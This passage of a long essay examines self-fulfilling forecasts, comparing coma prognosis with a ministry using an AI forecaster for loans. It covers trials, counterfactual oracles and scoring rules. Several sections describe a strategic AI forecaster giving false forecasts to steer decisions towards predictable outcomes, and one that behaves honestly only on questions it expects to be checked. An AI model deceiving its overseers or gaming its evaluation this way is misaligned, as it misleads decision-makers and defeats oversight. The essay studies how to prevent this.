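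One way to recover some evidence is to check the parts of a forecast that the decision can't affect. Mertens and colleagues mention research that examines patients' brains after death to see whether the damage was as severe as the prognosis implied. A ministry could do something similar for a closed shipyard. If the forecaster gave the yard a 15% chance because it expected European ferry orders to halve, officials can still count those orders after the yard closes, since the minister's refusal has almost no effect on them. Officials should ask for a separate forecast of ferry orders at the start, because it is easy to come up with a convenient reason afterwards. If the orders hold up, there is reason to doubt the 15%. If they do halve, the forecast could still have been wrong about how much the yard depended on ferries. The reason a language model gives for a number also may not be what produced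 it.

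## Whether institutions correct a forecaster they have come to rely on

Even a hospital that can discover its forecasts are too pessimistic may keep making them. Doctors have long known that a prognosis in coma can be self-fulfilling, and European guidelines tell them to wait at least three days and look for agreement between tests. Many still withdraw treatment earlier or on weaker evidence. A ministry that came to rely on an AI forecaster might be just as slow to correct the forecaster's errors, although it would probably replace the forecaster far more often than hospitals replace their tests.

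### How old mistakes get into new tests

Researchers check a new prognostic test by comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients. Meanwhile, doctors still use established tests to decide whether to continue treatment. Mertens and colleagues point out that the established tests therefore helped to cause the outcomes. They cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for the nerve-stimulation test, or about 8 wrong results in every 100 patients who could recover. The German study of patients who stayed on treatment found no false positives, but it had too few patients with good outcomes to rule out a rate of 7.7%.

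Suppose a hospital has 100 patients in a coma, and 50 of them would recover if treatment continued. The established test gives a poor prognosis to 44 patients, 40 who would not recover and 4 who would. Doctors withdraw treatment from all 44 and continue it for the rest, so the hospital records 46 recoveries and 54 poor outcomes. Researchers have also tried two new tests on the same patients without telling the doctors the results.

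| New test | Patients given a poor prognosis | Recorded poor outcomes it missed | Recorded recoveries it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | The 50 who could not recover | 4 of 54 | 0 of 46 |
| Repeats the established test's mistakes | Those 50 and the 4 who could | 0 of 54 | 0 of 46 |

Researchers who trust the record will choose the wrong test, because the one that repeats the old mistakes looks flawless and the one that makes no mistakes appears to have missed four poor outcomes. The established test also looks safe, because none of the 44 patients with a poor prognosis recovered.

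A new test can also affect treatment directly if the treating doctor sees the results. Mertens and colleagues give the example of an experimental EEG machine in the patient's room. A doctor who suspects that a pattern on the screen is a bad sign may become more willing to stop treatment. If treatment stops and the patient dies, the death seems to confirm the suspicion. In a 2014 review they cite, only 9 of 73 prognostic studies reported hiding the research results from the treating doctors. Some of the other 64 may have hidden them without saying so, and practice may have changed since then.

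Some recent studies have avoided this problem. In *Serial plasma proenkephalin A 119–159 and dipeptidyl peptidase 3 after cardiac arrest*, researchers measured two substances in the blood of 417 patients retrospectively, so the doctors could not have known the results when they made decisions. *Predictive value of resting-state fMRI graph measures in hypoxic encephalopathy* describes hospitals that kept MRI results out of their prediction protocol. But in both studies doctors used established tests to decide whether to withdraw life support, so mistakes in those tests could still have affected the outcomes.

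Hiding results from doctors can also harm patients. An EEG may reveal seizures that doctors could treat, and sometimes an experimental test gives the best information available. Mertens and colleagues accept that doctors may need to see the results in such cases, and ask researchers to leave those patients out of the data or at least report what happened.

Once a new test enters routine use, its mistakes start to affect the outcomes on record. *Outcome Prediction of Postanoxic Coma* compared automated methods of reading EEGs, using patients from earlier studies at five Dutch hospitals where doctors had used other tests to decide whether to withdraw treatment. Dutch guidelines have included early EEG since 2019. If researchers repeated the comparison with more recent patients, they might include some who died because a doctor had read their EEG pessimistically and withdrawn treatment. An algorithm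 trained on those records would learn to predict poor outcomes from the same EEG patterns. Mertens and colleagues think such a bias would at best persist and at worst grow with each round of training.

There is little evidence about whether pessimism has grown. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* (Daun, Ebert and colleagues, 2023) found that the odds of a poor prognosis at a hospital in Mannheim rose by about 20% a year between 2016 and 2021. The confidence interval ran from a 1% fall to a 45% rise, so there may have been no increase, and the death rate showed no clear trend. In Britain, doctors had earlier begun to wait longer before withdrawing treatment. *Post-cardiac arrest mortality is declining in the UK* reports that the median time from cardiac arrest to withdrawal rose from 2.5 to 3.3 days.

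### Guidelines and what doctors do

The 2025 European guidelines require doctors to wait at least 72 hours before assessing the prognosis, and to find at least two predictors that agree before concluding it is poor. According to *The neurological phoenix*, a summary of the guidelines, they also recognise an "indeterminate" prognosis, which calls for longer observation. Earlier versions gave similar advice about waiting, but doctors have often not followed it.

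Lopes, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2021 European Resuscitation Council-European Society of Intensive Care Medicine*, studied 301 patients at a Portuguese intensive care unit between 2018 and 2022. Doctors withdrew treatment from 111 of them, about half (57) within 72 hours. That proportion was almost the same before and after new European guidelines appeared in 2021. These figures include withdrawals for any reason, so some of the early ones may have been unrelated to the patient's brain.

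Elmer and colleagues report that, at their American centre, a quarter of withdrawals because of a poor neurological prognosis happened within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest and half within 76 hours, which suggests that nearly half came before the 72-hour mark. *Prevalence, reasons, and timing of decisions to withhold/withdraw life-sustaining therapy* reports even faster decisions among Japanese patients resuscitated with a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. The median time to the 510 decisions to withhold or withdraw treatment was two days, and more came on the first day than on any other. Most of these decisions rested on the neurological prognosis, but such patients are unusually ill and the support itself sometimes fails, so they are a poor guide to coma patients in general.

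Doctors who wait may still act on too little evidence. Smith, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, studied 69 patients at an Australian hospital whose doctors had withdrawn treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis. At first, only 14 of 39 cases met the European requirement of two unfavourable findings. After the hospital began processing a blood test for nerve damage within two hours, 19 of 30 did. In seven of the eleven cases that still did not meet it, the blood test was unfavourable but the doctors had recorded no second finding. The typical time to a decision went from about 87 hours to 88.

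Practice at the Portuguese and German hospitals also changed little after their guidelines changed. In Portugal, the share of patients who had the same blood test rose from 1% to 35%, but doctors used the other tests about as often as before. In Mannheim, a 2017 update to the German guidelines had no detectable effect on the number of tests per patient. Doctors there also withdrew treatment from 19 of the 52 patients whose prognosis they had rated indeterminate. Each finding comes from a single hospital, but together they suggest that a new guideline or test has more effect on which results doctors collect than on when they stop treatment.

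Lopes and colleagues offer some evidence that closer adherence to the guidelines goes with later withdrawal of treatment. However, one point of their seven-point adherence score was for not withdrawing treatment within 72 hours, so part of the relationship follows from how they defined the score.

Local habits may also play a part. When Elmer and colleagues asked specialists to judge whether patients could have recovered, those at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than those from elsewhere. They may have judged the cases better or grown used to the pessimism at their hospital. Hospitals that review their past decisions using only their own staff could easily confirm the beliefs that led to those decisions.

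### Rules that check accuracy

Medical rules can make a prediction model harder to correct. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that a model generally enters a treatment protocol because it predicted accurately in validation studies, and that several guidelines and reviews treat that accuracy as sufficient. One of their examples is the American Joint Committee on Cancer's 2016 criteria for accepting prognostic models.

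Even very accurate prognoses can leave open whether the patients could have recovered with treatment. Lopes and colleagues mention a study of 28 European centres in which every patient with a poor prognosis under the European rules had a poor outcome. If doctors had withdrawn treatment from all of those patients, the outcomes would have been poor even if the rules were wrong. The comparison with Korean and Italian patients, whose treatment continued, is much better evidence for the rules.

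Regulators have relied on similar checks after a model enters use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues examined documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), dated 2021 to 2024. The FDA's principles call for monitoring throughout a product's life, and they let a manufacturer describe future updates in advance so that each one doesn't need new approval. The purpose is to keep patients safe when conditions change, but the monitoring seems to focus on predictive performance. The EMA's paper recommends planned monitoring of predictive performance only. Later versions of these documents may recommend more.

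Such a system could miss what happened at the hypothetical cancer centre, where updating the model restored its calibration but did not restore anyone's treatment. If the manufacturer had described that kind of update in advance, the update could have gone ahead without a new approval, and the monitoring would have shown an improvement. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that regulators may also need to track changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes. They warn that comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction can mislead, because other things change at the same time.

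### Testing and following an AI forecaster

A ministry that tested AI forecasters on its past loan decisions would have the same problem as the coma researchers, because a system would be marked down for being right about yards the ministry had wrongly refused. If the ministry left out every yard it had refused, the remaining cases might not be representative, as Elmer and colleagues note about coma research. The ministry would be left mostly with yards that officials already thought promising.

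A ministry should find it easier than a hospital to hide a new forecaster's answers during a trial. It can ask the system about each loan application and keep the answers sealed until officials have made their decisions. A sealed forecast might contain a warning that officials would have wanted to see, much as an EEG might reveal a seizure. But they could keep using their existing advice, and a few weeks' delay rarely puts a shipyard out of business. It would be riskier to test past cases afterwards, as the blood researchers did, because a language model may have learned during training which shipyards closed.

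Once officials start to use the forecaster, they may find it hard to go against its advice. A failed loan already attracts more blame than a refused one, and an official who had lent despite a 15% forecast would also have to explain why she didn't follow it. She may therefore refuse the loan even if she has good reasons to think the forecast is wrong.

In medicine, fear of blame can instead lead doctors to continue treatment despite a poor prognosis. Abboud and colleagues describe a survey in which doctors named legal concerns as the most common obstacle to doing what they thought best. In another, doctors in Texas who worried a great deal about liability were more likely to say that treating someone in a persistent vegetative state was not futile. Continuing treatment is also how a mistaken poor prognosis comes to light. For the official, the safest choice is to accept a pessimistic forecast,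 which keeps any mistake hidden, so the ministry may be worse placed than the hospital to discover its forecaster's mistakes. The reverse could hold for warnings of epidemics or attacks, where officials risk more blame for ignoring the forecast.

We don't yet know how much officials would defer to an AI forecaster, because there are few public cases of governments acting on one. Doctors' readiness to depart from guidelines suggests that professionals don't automatically follow written advice. But following those guidelines means waiting longer and running more tests, and people may find it easier to ignore advice that adds to their work than advice that reduces it. Officials may also follow a forecaster selectively. Abboud and colleagues report a study in which clinicians sometimes expressed a prognosis more strongly to match what they believed the family expected. Officials could similarly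 quote a forecast in a minister's briefing when it supports what the minister already wants and leave it out when it doesn't.

Official forecasts can stay biased even when their errors are public. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which has produced the government's economic forecasts since 2010, repeatedly expected productivity growth to recover towards its rate before the 2008 financial crisis. Growth kept falling short, but the Office did not cut its assumption sharply until November 2017. Its forecasters had regularly published reviews of their errors, and they had plausible reasons to expect a recovery. One case doesn't show how common such delays are, but if a visible error can last about seven years, an error hidden by a ministry's own decisions could last longer.

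### Why a new model may not bring a fresh start

Hospitals use the same prognostic tests for many years, whereas suppliers often replace AI models within months. A new model may well correct some of the old one's mistakes. If a quirk in its training made the old model underrate shipyards that build ferries, the new one probably won't have that quirk. Elections also bring in ministers who have no commitment to their predecessors' methods, and no ministry has used an AI forecaster for long enough to develop settled habits.

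But replacement helps much less if each model learns from a record that earlier models influenced. Suppose yards of a certain kind have a 30% chance of surviving with a loan and a 5% chance without one. At first the ministry lends to half of them. Each new forecaster then treats the latest overall survival rate as the yards' chance of surviving with a loan, and the ministry lends less as the forecast falls.

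| Forecaster | Forecast with a loan | Share of yards that get loans | Share that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 17.5% |
| First | 17.5% | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Third | 5% | 0% | 5% |

Three different companies could have built these systems, and the third one's forecast comes exactly true. With loans, the yards would still have a 30% chance. A more careful system would analyze the yards that received loans separately, and it would find the 30% if officials had not chosen the strongest yards for those loans. But once the ministry stops lending, no new results can correct the forecast, and the old loans will seem less relevant each year.

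This example exaggerates the danger for a general-purpose system, because one ministry's loan decisions will barely affect a system that learns from text about the whole world. The danger is greater on narrow subjects with few cases, especially if several governments follow similar forecasts. After a yard closes, journalists and officials also tend to write accounts of why it was bound to fail, and later models may learn from those accounts that such yards are hopeless.

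Replacing models frequently can even make errors harder to correct. It takes three years to find out whether the shipyard forecast was right, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model several times. Anyone who shows that the old forecasts were too low will hear that the new model is better, and may have no results to dispute this. Coma researchers, by contrast, can pool patients from several years because hospitals keep using much the same tests. A ministry would at least need to record which version of a model gave each forecast, since a supplier may update its system without changing the name.

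Officials can also use a new model to get a second opinion on old decisions with little effort. If it gives a 45% chance to the kind of yard that the old model gave 15%, they have a reason to look at how similar yards fared abroad. They would learn less if the two models agreed, because both may have been trained on the same closures.

A change of government might produce better evidence. A minister elected on a promise to save shipyards may lend to yards with poor forecasts, much as Korean doctors continue treatment despite poor test results. If many of those yards survive, the ministry will have evidence that the forecasts were too pessimistic, which it could not have obtained by refusing the loans. The comparison won't be clean, because a minister who rescues a yard for political reasons may also send it naval orders, which would help it survive. The new minister may also never hear of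 the result if the officials who advise on loans keep the same forecaster and judge it the same way.

Mertens and colleagues recommend that researchers avoid training new models on outcomes that current tests influenced, and clearly say so when they can't. A ministry could make this possible by recording, for each decision, what the forecast was and whether it affected the result. Britain's defence ministry, which keeps no central record of where AI has contributed to its policy papers, would have to start by creating one. Setting up such records would be easier while AI forecasters are new.

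## Whether the effect of advice can be tested by randomization

A ministry with a full record of an AI's forecasts still has to estimate what would have happened without them, and a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Medicine has a better method, the cluster randomized trial, which van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for prediction models. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or hospitals can see a model's forecasts, then compare average patient outcomes in the two groups.

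A randomized trial can measure the effect of advice even if researchers don't know which forecasts were right. If half of a large set of cancer centres had been randomly assigned to use the harmful radiotherapy model, survival would have been about 40% at those centres and 50% at the others. The trial would have shown the harm even though the model's AUC was higher where doctors used it.

### Trials of prediction models

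*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind at four American hospitals. Nurses who notice a worrying change in a patient tend to record extra observations. The CONCERN model uses these charting patterns to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate within 24 hours, and shows staff a green, yellow or red icon. The researchers randomly assigned 37 wards and intensive care units to show the icon and 37 to carry on as usual.

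Among 60,893 hospital stays, there were 181 deaths in the 33,024 stays with the icon (about 5.5 per 1,000) and 265 in the 27,869 without it (about 9.5 per 1,000). After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47% lower). Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, as one might expect if staff were acting on the warnings. The model had an AUC of about 0.95 during development, but nobody could have told from that figure whether using the model would save lives.

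The fall in deaths is harder to interpret because the researchers followed each patient only until the first bad event, which could be a death, a cardiac arrest, sepsis or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. A patient who was transferred and then died would count as a transfer rather than a death. Since the icon increased transfers, this rule may account for some of the apparent reduction in deaths.

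The researchers also excluded patients who had an order against resuscitation, or for comfort care only, before any of those events. A red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with the family, and the analysis would then exclude the patient. That would hide the kind of self-fulfilling forecast that worries coma researchers. Neither feature shows that the benefit was false, but a trial meant to detect self-fulfilling forecasts should count every death, regardless of what happened before it.

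*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a second trial with a favourable result. Physicians received a warning when an AI system, using a recording of a patient's heartbeat, classified the patient as at high risk of dying. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, and it met its primary outcome.

The wider evidence is less encouraging. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, reviewed 28 randomized trials of systems for spotting patients who are getting worse. For predictive models, they estimated that the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care. The interval ran from 0.61 to 2.31, so the models could have greatly lowered or raised the odds of death, and the reviewers had very low confidence in the estimate. Their main analysis of deaths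 used 13,716 observations, so it can't have included either of the two favourable trials, each of which was larger. They also refer to a later correction to the CONCERN trial.

Yin and colleagues argue that the effect of a warning may depend on how it reaches staff and what they do next, so similar algorithms can have different effects in different hospitals. Likewise, a trial in a labour ministry would test the forecaster together with the way officials there receive and act on its forecasts, so the result might not hold for an industry ministry that used the same system.

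### Why doctors do not draw lots over withdrawing treatment

In these trials, researchers randomly chose who received information, and doctors then treated patients as they thought best. The most direct way to find out how often a poor prognosis in coma is wrong would be to randomize treatment as well, by randomly choosing which patients with the same poor prognosis stay on life support.

Deciding at random whether to continue or stop life-sustaining treatment seems hard to justify. Doctors normally randomize patients only when they don't know which option is better for them. Stopping treatment because of a draw could kill someone who would have recovered, which is a serious risk when the prognosis is in doubt. If the prognosis is credible, continuing treatment because of a draw could leave a man alive in a condition he would have refused, so the more convincing a prognostic test seems, the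 harder it is to defend an experiment to check it. Families also try to decide as the patient would have wanted, and a draw ignores those wishes.

Current trials take the more modest step of separating the doctor who makes the forecast from the decision. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (Holgersson, Niemelä and colleagues, 2025) describes one part of STEPCARE, a trial intended to include 3,500 adults who are unconscious after a cardiac arrest. The trial randomly varies how hospitals manage the patients' fever, sedation and blood pressure.

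Prognosis could distort the results of such a trial. A doctor who believed in the temperature device might be more hopeful about the patients who had it and treat them for longer, so more of them would survive even if the device did nothing. In STEPCARE, therefore, an experienced physician who doesn't know which treatments the patients received assesses those still unconscious in intensive care after 72 hours. The physician makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support. Before this assessment, doctors are not supposed to withdraw life support because they expect a poor recovery.

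The arrangement makes the comparison between treatments fairer, but a wrong prognosis can still come true when the treating doctors act on it. Moseby‐Knappe, Westhall and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, their plan for a related study of whether tests can predict recovery as early as 24 hours after the arrest. Experts who don't know the outcomes will reread the patients' EEGs and brain scans, but the treating doctors will already have seen their own hospital's readings and may have used them to decide whether to withdraw life support.

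As a partial check, a laboratory will measure neurofilament light, a marker of brain injury, in stored blood after the trial ends, so no doctor can have acted on the results. If patients who died after withdrawal had low levels, some might have recovered. High levels would be reassuring, though the threshold for "high" will come from earlier trials, where withdrawal may have influenced some of the deaths.

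Moseby‐Knappe and colleagues can also learn whether sedation distorts the test results, because STEPCARE randomly assigns patients to deep or minimal sedation. They expected the last six-month follow-ups to finish by the end of 2026. As in this trial, researchers can randomize something that may distort a forecast, even when they can't randomize the decision based on it.

Hospitals could go further by randomizing at the level of the hospital instead of the patient. A trial could randomize which hospitals see the results of a new test, or whether a hospital waits three days or seven before it considers withdrawing life support, and then compare how many patients recover. It would have to be very large, because mistaken withdrawals may prevent only about one good recovery per hundred patients. STEPCARE, by comparison, is designed to detect a difference of 5.6 percentage points in deaths.

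### What a government could randomize

A ministry can likewise test a forecaster without randomizing its decisions about shipyards. It could randomize which offices receive forecasts, when they start to receive them, and how the forecasts are presented.

Suppose the labour ministry tells its regional offices to cut half their grants for training schemes. As before, 60% of the established schemes succeed with or without a grant, while the newer schemes succeed 40% of the time with a grant and 20% without one. The ministry randomly divides the offices into three groups, each responsible for 100 established schemes and 100 newer ones. The AI forecaster assesses every scheme, but the first group never sees the assessments.

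| What the offices see | Grants they renew | Successes out of 200 | AUC of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | Half of each kind | 90 | 0.65 |
| Chance of success with a grant | The established schemes | 80 | 0.71 |
| Chance with a grant and chance without one | The newer schemes | 100 | 0.60 |

The AUC column uses the forecast of success with a grant in all three groups, so the forecasts are identical. If the ministry judged the trial by accuracy, it would choose the second format, which led to the fewest successes. It would make the right choice if it counted successes instead. The example assumes that the forecaster is right about what happens without a grant and that offices respond sensibly. A real trial wouldn't depend on these assumptions, because it would measure what the offices did with the forecasts. But it would need more schemes than the example has to separate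 such differences from luck.

Other features of the advice would be just as easy to vary. Some officials could write down their own estimate before seeing the forecast, and others afterwards. Some could receive only a probability, and others a probability with reasons. A ministry could also copy STEPCARE and have one unit obtain the forecasts without recommending a decision. It could then compare the results with those of offices that receive a recommendation.

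Officials may object to keeping useful advice from half their colleagues. One answer is to give it to everyone eventually, in random order. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, plan a trial of this type, called a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups that have started to use the system are compared with those still waiting. Since more groups have the system in later months, researchers have to separate its effect from anything else that changes over time. A labour ministry would find that difficult if a recession began halfway through the trial.

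It would also be hard to keep the forecasts away from the comparison offices. In the CONCERN trial, patients moved between units that showed the icon and units that did not. In government the advice can spread too, because officials talk to each other and can ask a commercial AI forecaster the same question for a few dollars. If the comparison offices did so without reporting it, the trial would understate the forecaster's effect, whether good or bad. Offices can also affect each other's results. For example, a region that lost its grants might send its unemployed to a neighbouring region's schemes.

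Researchers can still run experiments on advice to officials. The economists Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini did so with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard them. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

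The Brazilian experiments show that researchers can randomize information for politicians and find that it changes policy. But tax letters are a favourable case. They are cheap, each municipality can decide about them separately, and the evidence came from finished trials, so a mayor's reaction could not make it true or false. The second experiment also measured whether municipalities adopted the policy, whereas a test of an AI forecaster would have to continue until the ministry knew whether its decisions had turned out better.

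Randomization also can't be used for many of the decisions governments most want advice on. A country has only one finance ministry and perhaps one large shipyard, so there may be no second group to compare. Even with several groups, few ministers would choose at random which regions to warn of a flood or an attack.

### Erasing some answers unread

A trial can show whether advice helps, but it doesn't give the forecaster a reason to be honest. Chance could be used differently to do that, as Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke propose with their "counterfactual oracle" in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*. After the system answers, and before anyone reads the answer, a random draw determines whether to erase it. If the answer is erased, nobody ever sees it, and the developers later score it against what happened. Otherwise people read it, and the system gets the same fixed reward whatever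 happens.

The system's score now depends only on answers that nobody read, so it can't improve its score by influencing anyone. In the earlier bank example, the true chance of a run is 10% plus eight-tenths of the announced chance, so a forecaster that minimized its expected Brier score would announce either 0% or 100%. Suppose the chance of a run is 30% if nobody announces anything. When the answer is erased, the honest forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, which is better than any other forecast's (lower is better). Forecasts of 0% and 100% have expected scores of 0.30 and 0.70.

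The drawback is that officials must sometimes do without advice. If a ministry asks 200 questions a year and erases one answer in twenty, it will have about ten answers to score each year, and it will wait three years for the results on the shipyards. For the erasure to work, nobody may put the same question to the system again. The ministry would also have to ignore how accurate the other 190 answers were when it renewed the contract. If it rewarded the supplier for those, the supplier would again gain from forecasts that made events more predictable.

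Yin and colleagues accepted medical trials in which the comparison group had a "silent or hidden alert", meaning that the system produced warnings that staff did not see. This group provides a fair test of the model's accuracy, because the warnings can't have changed the patients' treatment. Comparing these patients with those whose warnings staff could see shows whether the warnings helped. A ministry could likewise test whether its forecasts are accurate and whether they help by sealing a random share of them.

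Heitzig objects to a simpler version of this idea, in which a user asks the system to assume that its answer will be deleted or have no effect. That assumption is false once we have read the answer, so if the outcome depends on what we believe, the answer doesn't apply to our situation. For the start-up discussed earlier, the answer would be 40%, but the founder's chance would fall once she and her investors read that. The objection applies equally to the counterfactual oracle, because every answer that people read estimates what would have happened if they hadn't read it.

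The best reply begins with his own condition that the outcome must depend on the reader's beliefs, which next month's rainfall does not. The shipyard's survival may depend on the minister's beliefs only because they determine whether she makes the loan. In that case she can ask for two forecasts, one with the loan and one without, both assuming that nobody reads either. If the forecasts are 60% and 5%, they remain correct after she reads them, because reading them affects whether she makes the loan but not the yard's chances in either case.

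The objection still holds if the forecast leaks and suppliers react to it, but even then the unread answer may be useful. In the bank example, publishing "30%" would raise the true chance to 34%, so the forecast would be four points too low, but the system had no incentive to choose it for its effect on depositors. Officials could start from that forecast, as Heitzig's method does, and adjust it for the reaction themselves. In the start-up example, reactions are much stronger, so the unread answer would be badly misleading without such an adjustment.

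Combining erasure with separate forecasts for each option creates a further difficulty. After an answer is erased, officials still have to decide whether to lend to the yard, and they will tend to lend to yards they already like. The ministry would then test the "with the loan" forecast mainly on those yards. To test it on the others, the ministry would need to make the loan decision itself partly random.

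### Giving every option a chance

Randomizing the decision would also help with the problem that Othman and Sandholm identified, in which a forecaster talks the minister out of a loan with a false forecast that nobody tests. Boeken and colleagues credit Chen and co-authors with a solution in 2011, in which the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the forecaster's score by the chance that the chosen option had.

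Suppose the ministry announces that it will lend with 90% probability if the forecaster puts the yard's chances with the loan above 50%, and with 10% probability otherwise. The yard's true chances are still 60% with the loan and 5% without, and the forecaster reports the 5% honestly.

| Forecast with the loan | Chance of a loan | Expected Brier score | Expected score after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
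| 60% (true) | 90% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 4% (false) | 10% | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Lower scores are better in both columns. The false forecast still gets the better ordinary Brier score, even though the ministry sometimes lends anyway, because a refusal usually leads to an outcome that is easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove that, in general, giving every option some chance of being chosen is not enough to make ordinary scoring reward truthful forecasts.

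Dividing by the chance solves the problem because the forecaster's influence on the decision cancels out:

chance of loan × (score with loan ÷ chance of loan) + chance of refusal × (score without loan ÷ chance of refusal) = score with loan + score without loan.

Both forecasts now count fully towards the forecaster's expected score, whatever it says. It can gain nothing by steering the ministry towards the more predictable option, and it does best by giving its honest forecast for each.

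The method puts heavy weight on rare events. If the ministry lends despite the 4% forecast, the penalty on that forecast is multiplied by ten, because a loan had only a 10% chance. With a 1% chance, the penalty would be multiplied by a hundred, and a supplier's income could depend on a single yard. The ministry must also know the chance of each option. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can estimate the weights without bias. A ministry that runs its own lottery knows them exactly, but a minister who considers the forecast alongside the budget and the next election could hardly say how likely she had been to lend.

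A simpler arrangement, borrowing from the counterfactual oracle, would score the forecaster only on applications decided by chance. After receiving the forecasts, the ministry could pick one application in twenty at random and decide it by coin toss, ignoring the forecast. Since the forecast couldn't affect those decisions, the ordinary Brier score would work again, as long as the forecast didn't leak to the yard's suppliers.

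The lottery can keep a strategic forecaster honest only if it includes yards whose prospects look terrible and yards whose prospects look excellent. Officials would probably prefer to hold it only for borderline cases, as some research funders already do when applications are equally good. But if the ministry tossed a coin only for yards with forecasts between 45% and 55%, the forecaster could avoid the test by reporting 4%.

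Boeken and colleagues offer two other solutions. One, suited to a ministry with many similar cases, compares the forecast for each option with the share of cases that succeeded under that option. It corrects for the gap that luck alone would produce, so it penalizes a forecaster for being wrong but not for predicting an uncertain event. The method needs at least two cases under each option, so it can't test the forecast for yards with loans if no yard ever receives one.

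The other solution scores the forecaster by the result, as before, but adds a small bonus for accuracy and needs no lottery. Ignoring the cost of the loan, suppose the forecaster earns one point if the yard survives and up to half a point for accuracy. Talking the ministry out of the loan would lower the yard's chance of survival from 60% to 5%, so the forecaster would lose 0.55 points on average. Better accuracy could gain it at most 0.5, so misleading the ministry would lower its expected score. But the ministry has to know beforehand that the options' expected results differ by more than the largest possible bonus. The forecast for the rejected option can also still be wrong without penalty. Boeken and colleagues show that no scoring rule can prevent this if the ministry always chooses the option with the best forecast.

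Officials who want honest forecasts for every option therefore face much the same problem as the coma researchers, because they have to be willing to choose an option with a bad forecast. A labour ministry could probably defend deciding one in twenty small training grants by coin toss, but no government could defend deciding that way whether to evacuate a city before a flood, and the more it trusted the forecast, the less defensible the toss would be. A forecaster that had proved honest about training grants might not be equally honest about floods, because a capable system could easily tell the two kinds of question apart and work out that nobody would ever toss a coin over the second.

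## What can be learned when a decision is made only once

Medical researchers can study forecasts because hospitals see many patients with similar conditions. Each patient has one outcome, which doctors can record on a standard scale after a fixed time, and treating one patient usually has little effect on the next. Researchers can therefore use some patients to estimate what would have happened to others under different treatment. The decisions that matter most to governments tend to lack at least one of these features. For example, even a government willing to choose at random whether to evacuate a city would have very few such decisions to compare.

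### Wars, bank rescues and mergers

Wars between states are so rare that a government that adopted an AI forecaster and then had ten peaceful years would have learned almost nothing about the forecaster. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Of the largest quarter of these wars, ten began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. Luck could explain this "long peace", which many people see as proof that the world changed after 1945. When Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. If large wars kept to their post-war rate, it would take about another hundred years to distinguish the long peace from luck by the usual statistical standard.

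Bank rescues are also rare, and their outcomes are harder to define. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) lists 164 banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. It generally counts an episode as a crisis only if losses were severe or the authorities used at least three of six major measures, such as nationalizing banks or guaranteeing their debts. Whether a crisis is recorded therefore depends partly on what the authorities decided to do.

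In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day, nearly a quarter of its deposits. The American authorities protected all its depositors and set up a new lending facility for banks. Laeven and Valencia think this early action stopped the runs from spreading, and they don't classify the episode as a systemic crisis. If an AI forecaster had warned of a systemic crisis, the warning would be scored as a false alarm against their database, even if a crisis would have happened without the intervention.

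The same rescue shows how one case can affect another. The authorities protected one bank's depositors partly to keep depositors at similar banks calm, so we can't learn from the banks they didn't rescue what would have happened without the rescue. Studies of vaccines have the same problem, because unvaccinated people catch fewer infections when their neighbours are vaccinated.

Mergers are more common, but they also affect other firms. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023), in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, studied 50 deals between American makers of packaged consumer goods across 130 product markets. In the quarter of cases with the largest price increases, the merging firms raised their prices by an average of 10.0% and their rivals by 6.9%. An official who used the rivals as a comparison group would conclude that the merger had raised prices by only 3.1%. If the rivals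 raised their prices because of the merger, that figure would miss most of its effect. Mergers can also change how much people buy and which products remain on sale, so a deal that lowered prices might still leave shoppers with less choice.

### How many decisions a trial needs

Suppose a certain kind of decision succeeds 50% of the time without an AI forecaster and 40% of the time with one. A trial that compares the two needs enough cases to tell the difference from luck. A standard formula, given by Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, puts the number at

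cases in each arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the forecaster makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). With two arms, the government needs 770 decisions, which would take 77 years at ten comparable decisions a year. All the banking crises recorded worldwide since 1970 would fill less than half of one arm.

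| Success without the forecaster | Success with it | Cases in each arm (about) | Years at ten decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 1,560 | 312 |
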